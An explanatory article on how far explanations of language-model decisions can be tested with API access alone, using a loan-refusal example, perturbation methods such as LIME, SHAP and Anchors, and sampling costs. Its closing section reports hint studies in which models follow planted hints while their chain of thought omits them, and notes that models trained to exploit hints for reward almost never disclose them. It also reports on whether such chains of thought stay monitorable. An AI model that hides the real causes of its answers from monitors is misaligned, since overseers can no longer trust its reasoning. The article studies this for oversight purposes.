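# How Faithful Explanations of AI Models Can Be with API Access Only

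## What a faithful explanation is and what each kind of access allows

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is faithful if it gives the real causes of that behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. Explanations often have one of these properties without the other. This matters more as people leave more decisions to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text. Most people outside the companies that develop the strongest models can use them only through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send text to the company's computers and get text back, sometimes with a few probabilities. How much they can find out about the causes of an answer depends on what the API returns and what they can change.

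Suppose a bank sends a loan application to a model, and the model outputs "declined". When the bank asks for a reason, the model outputs "low income". The applicant does earn little, a human loan officer might well give the same reason, and most readers would accept it, but none of this shows that income affected the decision. The refusal may have been caused by the postcode, the surname or a spelling mistake, and the model may have output "low income" only because those words often follow a refused loan in its training text.

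### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A system trained to imitate human explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the process that produced the prediction. The paper illustrates the harm with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

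Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write an answer key to check explanations against. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as if they had mattered to the model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

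Perfect faithfulness is also impossible, because an explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the model computed. The two will therefore diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg think searching for these counterexamples is unproductive and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough when the model judges the tone of film reviews but not when it answers questions, or it might be faithful only for a group of similar inputs. For example, "low income" could be a good explanation of why the model refuses salaried applicants but a worthless one for the self-employed.

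That still leaves "reasoning process" undefined. Jacovi and Goldberg collected the assumptions with which researchers had been filling the hole, without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

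Two computer programs can make identical predictions through different reasoning. One program may compute a weighted score from an applicant's income and debts, while another looks up each decision in a table filled in by running the first program. They agree on every application, but only the first does any arithmetic on income. Even a complete record of inputs and outputs would therefore not determine a model's reasoning, and in practice nobody can try every input. An outsider who sees only the text passing through an API can narrow down what goes on inside the model but cannot settle it.

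### Three things "low income" might offer

The two words could be a claim about behaviour, that changing some part of the input changes the output. In this case, the claim is that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more and everything else had stayed the same. Anyone who can submit applications can test this by raising the income figure and resubmitting. The test is a causal experiment on the real system, and it needs no theory of what happens inside.

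Changing one input at a time can still mislead. Suppose the model refuses whenever the income is below a threshold or the postcode is on a bad list, and this applicant fails on both counts. Raising the income or changing the postcode alone does not change the decision, so an evaluator who tries one change at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though either is enough for a refusal. The assumption that inputs contribute independently fails here, and only changing both together reveals it.

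An explanation might instead help someone predict what the model will do with other applicants. Researchers test this by showing people an input and an explanation, but not the model, and asking them to guess the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this procedure to Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, researchers can count how often its decisions match the original's. Accurate predictions are useful, but they don't show what caused a decision. If the model refuses applicants by postcode and most people in the refused districts earn little, "low income" will predict most refusals correctly. It will fail for well-paid applicants from those districts, who are refused because of their postcode.

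Finally, a mechanistic claim describes the internal steps by which the model gets from input to output. In this example, the claim would be that the model internally represented the income as low, and that this representation pushed the answer towards refusal. Two models can match on every behavioural claim and still differ in these internal steps. To test a mechanistic claim, an evaluator has to look inside the computation and preferably intervene on it. Activation patching, for example, replaces an internal value with the value from another input.

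In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) applied this distinction to the explanations that language models write of their own answers. A typical existing test of these explanations inserts a word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Even when an explanation is consistent with the answer, the process that generated it may differ from the process that generated the answer. They ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data, which would be odd if all of them measured faithfulness.

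How much the mechanism matters depends on what the reader needs to know. An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know whether a higher salary would change the decision, and a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know whether a different surname would. Claims about the model's behaviour are enough to answer both questions. The mechanism becomes important when the concern is untested inputs, because past results alone do not show which rule produced them.

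### What there is to see inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) outlines the usual design, the transformer. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. Further steps combine information from different positions and process the result. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

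A log-probability is the logarithm of one of those probabilities. Programmers prefer logarithms because they can add them for successive tokens instead of multiplying probabilities. If the model gives "declined" a probability of 0.90, the natural logarithm is about −0.11; at 0.60 it is about −0.51. If the bank doubles the income on the form and the probability of "declined" drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the model will probably still output "declined". The log-probabilities would then show that income had a large effect on the decision, even though the text hadn't changed.

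Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for one input. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. A gradient measures how much the output would shift if one of these numbers changed very slightly. Computing gradients requires the weights, or the help of someone who has them.

### The ladder of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classified kinds of access using terms from security and software testing. With black-box access, users can submit inputs they design and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as sampling probabilities or neuron activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further.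 They also coined "de facto white-box" for users who can run any process they like on a system but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters, so the difference matters for theft but not for explaining a model.

"Grey-box" is too broad to be useful on its own, so it is clearer to state what the evaluator can access. The term covers both a user who gets one log-probability per token and a user who can read every activation. When Casper and colleagues compare techniques, they treat sampling probabilities as the typical grey-box case and therefore rule out mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal steps. But a user who could read activations could do some of it.

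| Access | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can change | Term in Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Generated text | The input | Black-box |
| Log-probabilities | Text and the log-probabilities of some candidate tokens | The input | Grey-box |
| Raw chain of thought and prefilling | The reasoning text before the answer | The input, the opening of the reply and, where the API accepts it, the reasoning | No separate term |
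| Fine-tuning through an API | Text from the retrained model | The weights, unseen, by supplying training examples | No separate term |
| Reading activations | Internal values for each input | The input | Grey-box |
| Writing activations | Internal values for each input | The input and the internal values | Grey-box at least |
| Weights | Everything, gradients included | Everything | De facto white-box, or white-box if copying is possible |

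The order is rough. A provider can offer fine-tuning and withhold log-probabilities, or the reverse.

Even with the lowest level of access, an evaluator can estimate probabilities by submitting the same application many times and counting the answers. By the usual statistical standards, about 30 runs of each version will reveal a fall from 0.90 to 0.60, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 takes about 15,000 runs of each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so at a thousand tokens per run, 15,000 runs of one version cost $750. That is affordable for one question about one applicant, but testing each of 200 words in the application to the same precision would cost $150,000. A single request for log-probabilities can replace much of this counting, at least when the model answers without reasoning first.

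The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Prefilling means writing the first words of the reply and letting the model continue. Both let the evaluator intervene between input and answer, by cutting a step from the reasoning or starting the reply with "Approved, because", and check whether the decision changes. A provider's summary of the reasoning does not allow this, because the model did not produce its answer from the summary. Raw reasoning text may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and the same caution applies to a model that appears to think aloud.

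Fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, can bring out abilities that the model had not displayed. But it also changes the model, so an explanation of the fine-tuned model's refusals may not apply to the original. An evaluator who reads activations may find an internal value that rises whenever the stated income is low, and still not know whether the decision depends on it. Writing activations can show whether it does, because the evaluator can set that value and see if the answer changes.

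Research papers often use "black-box" for any method that needs no gradients, including methods that no public API for a leading model would support. Shapley values are an example. They score each input token by how much its presence changes the model's output, averaged over many combinations of the other tokens, and computing them requires no access to the model's internals. But in the version that Parcalabescu and Frank use, the output is a probability, such as that of the next word. Because the number of combinations doubles with every token, they sample 2*p* + 1 combinations for *p* tokens, which means 401 probabilities for a 200-token application. They worked with open models, so they could read each probability directly. Someone using an API that returns only text would have to estimate each one by sampling repeatedly and counting the results.

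### What public APIs expose in late 2026

For their strongest models the leading developers offer little beyond text, and some of what they used to offer is on its way out.

OpenAI withholds log-probabilities from its top models. According to the 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra does not support them, nor does it support custom values of temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option, but GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. OpenAI did not mention log-probabilities in its changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November.

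A June 2026 paper on surrogate models (open models that researchers study in place of closed ones) reported that the Claude and GPT-5 families gave users no log-probabilities. This was too broad for GPT-5. Customers posting in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though requests for two or more alternative tokens often ended in a server error. The original GPT-5 returned only a message that reasoning models do not support the feature. The paper's statement is therefore true of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but not of several other OpenAI models. Any log-probabilities still available in the GPT-6 family describe the model with reasoning switched off, so a bank that runs its loan decisions with reasoning on would learn about a different computation from the one it uses.

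OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says that customers can request a summary of the model's reasoning but not the raw text. They can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and return it with the next message, but they cannot read it. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to show users the raw reasoning of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not show theirs for the time being.

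Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise returns a summary and never the raw chain of thought, and many of its models return no reasoning text by default. According to Anthropic's guidance for developers moving to Claude Fable 5, the API rejects reasoning blocks that a customer has edited, reordered or partly dropped. For some accounts, the API also returns an error if anything before a reasoning block has changed, unless the customer discards the block. On those accounts, a researcher can't keep the model's reasoning about the loan, change the income in the application above it, and test which of the two the next answer follows. Prefilling also returns an error on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The current model is Fable 5.2, which has a separate *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

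| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | None on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol; on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only with reasoning off; GPT-6.2 unconfirmed | None as of June 2026, by the surrogate-model paper | None through the OpenAI-compatible route in 2025; Google's own route unconfirmed |
| Reasoning | Summary on request, no raw text (GPT-5.5 guide) | Summary or nothing, no raw text | Unconfirmed |
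| Prefilling | No mention in the GPT-6 guide | Error on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1; 5.2 unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Fine-tuning | Not on GPT-6 Astra; on some older models, for existing customers, until January 2027 | Through Amazon Bedrock, according to Tessl | Through Vertex AI, according to Tessl |

The evidence on Google's Gemini models is thin. The only firm point concerns an interface that lets customers reuse software written for OpenAI's API. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a customer, Jiri_Podivin, asked why this interface had rejected a request for log-probabilities and was told that it did not yet support them. Gemini's own interface may well differ.

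Fine-tuning is the clearest case of providers withdrawing access. OpenAI closed its self-serve service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to any organisation that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions. Tessl (2026), a software vendor, wrote after the May announcement that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for either claim, and it does not establish that the newest models are included.

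## Changing the input and watching the output

An evaluator who receives only text from an API can still run an experiment, because the evaluator writes the input. For example, the evaluator can change only the income on one application and resubmit it. Because the postcode stays the same, this separates the effect of a low income from that of a postcode where most people earn little, which the bank's records of past decisions cannot do.

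*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the notation of causal inference to distinguish observing an input from setting it. E[Y | X = x] is the average output among cases where an input happened to have the value x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average output when someone sets the input to x. The two can differ widely, and calculating the second from the first usually requires assumptions about what causes what in the world. This is easier for a computer program, because whoever runs it sets the inputs. Income and postcode may be related outside the computer, but they affect the program's output only as inputs.

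This method measures the total effect of an input change, E[Y(x′)] − E[Y(x)], where x is the original application, x′ is the changed one, and Y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it approves. The expectations average over the model's random choice of tokens. If the model refuses the original in 90% of runs and the version with double the income in 60%, the total effect is −0.30. It is "total" because it combines every route from the change to the answer. The new income might affect the answer directly or by altering the chain of thought. Changing the input is enough to measure the total effect, but separating these routes requires intervening between input and output.

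One precaution is to send the two versions in random order. If all the originals went out on Monday and all the changed copies on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of income.

### How many runs an answer takes

Comparing one answer from before a change to the input with one from after it can mislead, because two runs of the same input can also give different answers (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*). Customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot reduce the randomness, so they have to repeat each query.

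For a yes-or-no answer, the standard calculation gives the number of runs of each version as

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. With that many runs, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. (The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with both numbers taken from the normal curve.) Telling 0.90 from 0.60 takes only 29 or so runs a side, but telling 0.52 from 0.50 takes about 9,800, because the difference is squared in the denominator and halving it roughly quadruples the work.

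A regulator would want to know if one surname raises the refusal rate from 50% to 52%, because that is 20 more refusals per thousand applicants. Testing for a difference that small with 9,800 runs per surname costs about $980 at GPT-6 Astra's five cents a run. For the same price, the regulator could also swap the surname in 9,800 different applications and run each version once. This measures the average effect across applicants, though the average can be near zero even when the surname hurts some applicants and helps others.

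Testing many inputs requires more runs for each one. If an evaluator tests 200 words at the 5% level and none of them has any effect, about ten will seem to have an effect by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 200, which multiplies the runs needed per word by about 2.6.

Outputs such as letters and medical recommendations can't be compared by counting refusals. Rauba and colleagues sample the same number of outputs from the original and changed inputs, then score how similar the outputs are using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compare the similarities among the original's outputs with the similarities between the two sets. Then they shuffle all the outputs between the sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets show a gap as large as the real one. Shuffling adds no model calls. A null result means only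 that the similarity scores did not change. The meaning may still have changed, since two letters that differ by the word "not" may get nearly the same embedding.

### Scoring every part of the input

These experiments test a part of the input, or feature, that the evaluator already suspects of influencing the output, such as income or surname. If the evaluator doesn't suspect a particular feature, they can compute an attribution score for every feature. The simplest method is leave-one-out deletion. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) defines the score of a feature x as h(X) − h(X∖{x}), the output on the full input minus the output with x removed. Each score estimates the total effect of deleting that feature.

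Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) describe a variant for text-only APIs in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions along with a helpful passage, split the passage into three parts, and kept any part that was enough by itself for a correct answer. Within those parts, they blanked out one fifth of the words at a time and noted which gaps made the answer wrong. They report 16 calls per question, though the steps as described can add up to 19. The method found an explanation for 100 of the 224 questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly with the whole passage, and for 149 of the 227 that GPT-4o did. It needs few calls because it tries each variant only once, so a random error by the model can be mistaken for an effect of the missing words.

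Deleting one thing at a time also fails when features interact, as the applicant's income and postcode did. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many words at once:

1. Make many copies of the input, each missing a random selection of words.
2. Send each copy to the model and record the answer. A probability is best, but a plain yes or no will do.
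3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the answers from which words are present, using only a few words. The coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a small classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that on one post the classifier was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the original input, no linear formula will be faithful. They suggest reporting how well the formula predicts the model's answers on the altered copies.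 Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions against overlooking this kind of uncertainty.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players, and the score of feature i is its average effect on the output over every order in which the features could join an empty input:

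φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The scores always add up to the model's output minus its baseline output with no features present. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's yields the same scores if it uses the right weights. This version, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer model calls than earlier ways of estimating the scores.

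Two imaginary loan models show what the averaging does. Both assess an applicant with a low income and a bad postcode. One model refuses applicants only if they have both, and the other refuses them if they have either.

| | Refuses only if both faults are present | Refuses if either fault is present |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each fault | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each fault | ½ | ½ |
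| What the applicant must correct | Either one | Both |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 2 for the first model and 0 for the second, although each case has exactly one refusal that needs explaining. The Shapley values correctly add up to 1 in each case, but they are the same for both models, so an applicant can't use them to decide what to correct.

SHAP also needs a definition of "absent", because a loan model normally expects every form to include an income. Lundberg and Lee defined the output for a partial input as the model's average output given the known features. Janzing and colleagues showed that this can credit a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and uses no other feature. Half the applicants live in those postcodes, and they are exactly the applicants with low incomes. A low income then implies a refused postcode, so SHAP gives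 income half the credit for the refusal. If the software instead fills in missing features from the general population, ignoring the correlation, income gets no credit. Lundberg and Lee had proposed this second method as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the correct method, because it matches what happens when someone sets an input directly.

Random outputs cause a further problem. The calculation uses the output for each combination of features several times, and Naudot and colleagues show that the scores may not add up if the model is called again each time. Storing the first output and reusing it ensures that the scores add up exactly, but their total is still noisy because each stored output is a single random draw. Averaging out the noise is expensive. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, so running each one 29 times takes about 29,700 calls,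 or nearly $1,500 at five cents a call, to explain one decision.

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later method by LIME's inventors, explains a prediction with a rule, whereas LIME and SHAP give scores. It addresses a weakness of LIME, which gave the word "not" a positive influence on the predicted sentiment of one sentence. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" has the same influence in another sentence. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the prediction almost never changes, whatever happens to the rest of the input. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor was the pair "not" and "bad". The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It tests candidate rules by replacing the words outside them with similar words of the same part of speech, and uses most of its model calls on the most promising candidates. It stops when there is high confidence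 that the prediction holds in at least 95% of altered inputs. On loan data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or less.

Anchors would distinguish the two imaginary loan models. The rule for the first model would require both faults, while the second model would have a separate rule for each fault. The method assumes that the same input always gives the same output. If the model refuses the unaltered application in only 90% of runs, no rule can reach 95% unless the evaluator repeats each query and takes the majority answer.

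### Changing a concept instead of a word

Blanking out words damages the text, and a model may react to the damage. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph led a classifier to answer "beagle" by keeping those parts and pasting other pictures over the rest. The classifier still answered "beagle" for dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies. This shows how it handles altered images, but may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs. A loan application can also express the same information in several places. Deleting "£18,000" does little to hide a low income if the form also mentions a part-time job in a café.

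Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) edit concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or wealth, with a method that needs only sampled text. A second language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites it to change or remove one of them, keeping everything else the same. They then sample the tested model's answers to both versions and measure the effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

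In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified as a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose candidate B, a 26-year-old woman, 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose candidate B, now a man, only 30% of the time. The swap had a total effect of −0.44, yet the model's explanations never mentioned gender.

The main experiments tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions from a social-bias test and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o, 0.28 on GPT-3.5 and 0.03 on Claude. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned wealth, but the two GPT models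 often chose the man who had asked for help when it didn't. So the mention of wealth was part of the reason the GPT models declined to choose, although in their explanations they attributed this to the ambiguity of the question.

Matton and colleagues also correlated each concept's effect with how often the explanations cited it. On the bias questions, the correlations were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, GPT-4o's correlation on the bias questions could plausibly be between 0.24 and 0.86. All three models are long out of date.

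Fifty responses reliably reveal only differences of about 0.28 or more when the rates are near one half, according to the formula above. Matton and colleagues therefore pool data across questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as gender and wealth, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it pulls unusual cases, which an auditor may be looking for, towards the average. The rewriting model also made occasional mistakes, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if a form gives both an income and a job title, changing only one may not change the answer because the model can still use the other.

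### Borrowing a cheaper model

LIME and SHAP typically need about a thousand queries per explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculated that explaining 50 examples with GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They proposed running the queries on a small open model instead and using its explanations for the expensive model.

To check whether the substitution is safe, they first compute both explanations on up to 50 inputs from the task and test whether the cheap one predicts the expensive model's answers to altered inputs at least 90% as well as the direct one does. They then use the small model only for inputs on which both models give the same answer, and query the expensive model for the rest. They report that this cut costs by 88.2% while keeping over 90% of the fidelity. For GPT-4o, the savings ranged from roughly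 ninefold to fourteenfold on film-review sentiment, but from about threefold to sixfold on exam questions.

Borrowed explanations lose some information. Liu and colleagues used the scores to decide which worked examples they could cut from a GPT-4o prompt while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On school chemistry questions, they could cut 49.2% of the examples using direct explanations and 41.0% using borrowed ones. They expect small and large models to diverge on hard reasoning, where their method falls back on the expensive model and saves less.

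For an auditor, the bigger drawback of an explanation borrowed from another model is that it is weaker evidence of why the real model made its decision. Two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and a fidelity score averaged over random deletions can stay above 90% while missing a small effect of surname. A borrowed explanation is a good, cheap way to find features that might matter, but the evaluator still has to change the surname in the real model's input and count how often the decision changes.

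### When the scores mislead

Direct explanations can also fail, partly because their scores depend on the baseline used for comparison. Naudot and colleagues use an empty prompt, Lundberg and Lee use an average over data, and someone else might use a typical successful applicant. With an empty prompt, the scores explain why the model gave this answer rather than the one it gives to a blank page. A different baseline changes what is being explained, so the scores change even though the model has not.

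Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a stronger result. It covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. A linear method, given a model that merely sums separate functions of each feature, scores each feature by its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method that requires gradients. The theorem makes two assumptions:

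- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks qualify.

Under these assumptions, no method that uses only the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. The proof changes how the model behaves far from the applicant. If more income helps near £18,000 in one model and hurts in another, Bilodeau and colleagues can give income the same score in both by changing how each model treats incomes around £100,000. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect, though researchers studying cancer trials had read SHAP scores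 that way.

This worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP fails on a typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for such failures in small neural networks, none of them language models, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in nearly every test, while LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tables. The proof assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. That would include an income figure but not a word that is either present or absent. The two imaginary loan models show the problem for present-or-absent features, since their Shapley values match but the right advice to the applicant differs.

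By contrast, *Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are a reliable tool for explaining language models in finance because they satisfy a list of sensible axioms. But Bilodeau and colleagues built their proof on SHAP's own axioms, so satisfying more axioms does not answer their objection. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that linear attributions fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features together.

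Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model until the answer is clear. They prove that this works if the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to have a 90% chance of catching a case where a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. That figure assumes each evaluation returns an exact number. If the API returns only text, a single comparison that can tell 0.50 from 0.51 takes about 39,000 runs for each input. A narrower question takes far fewer runs. For example, a large effect of one surname on one application may show up within 30.

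However many runs the evaluator does, the result covers only the inputs tested. A surname that makes no difference on English forms may still matter on Polish ones, and the evaluator can find out only by testing those too.

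## Testing what a model says about its own reasoning

An evaluator who can't test every word of a 200-word loan application could ask the model which words mattered. A self-explanation takes one call and may point to a cause that nobody had thought of testing. It may also be false, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. If the model attributes a refusal to low income, the evaluator can test that explanation in the same way as a loan officer's guess about why the model refused. The chain of thought needs the same caution. The model writes it before the answer, so it could have influenced the answer, but the order alone does not show that it did.

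### Adding a hint

Explanations have no answer key, so a hint test checks them against a cause that the evaluator has added. The evaluator asks a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and looks at the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. On the loan form, the hint could be a note saying that a senior colleague expects to decline the application.

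Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, Turpin's team either suggested an answer or made option (A) correct in every worked example in the prompt. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but the chain of thought did not mention it. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise a pattern like the repeated (A), and so should not be expected to report it. Even if that is why the chain of thought omits the hint, it is still unfaithful because it leaves out what caused the answer.

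In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a model has disclosed the hint. Models trained further to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

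Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint had suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones, but the kind of hint made a big difference:

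| What the hint claimed | Share of switches where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates also depend on the judging method. For the figures above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method, which first searched for key phrases and accepted any match, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, because it accepts a chain of thought that names the professor and then argues independently. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible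 changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hint and judging method produced it.

Random changes in the model's answers can also lower the score. Suppose 40 answers switch to the hinted option, 10 of them at random, and the reasoning mentions the hint in the other 30. The score is 75%, even though the model mentioned the hint every time it affected the answer.

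*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how often a model follows a hint without mentioning it, then subtracting how often it picks the same option when there is no hint. The paper tests eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on 60 graduate-level science questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. When a tag beside the question contained a wrong answer, every model scored above zero, from +0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to +0.38 for GPT-5.5.

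Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that required a calculation, following a 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues on Gemini models. One such hint gives the answer as (D × V + X) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. This works out to (3 × 21 + 23) mod 4 = 2, which means option C. A model that can't do this calculation silently has to write it out, which reveals the hint in its chain of thought. For most models, unmentioned hint-following fell to about chance, and GPT-5.5 dropped from +0.38 to +0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but nearly always wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the other models were unable to decode the hint silently or just less likely to act on it after reasoning at length.

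This is useful to anyone who monitors chains of thought for complicated wrongdoing, but much less useful to a regulator worried that surnames influence a model's decisions, because a model can react to a surname without writing out any reasoning.

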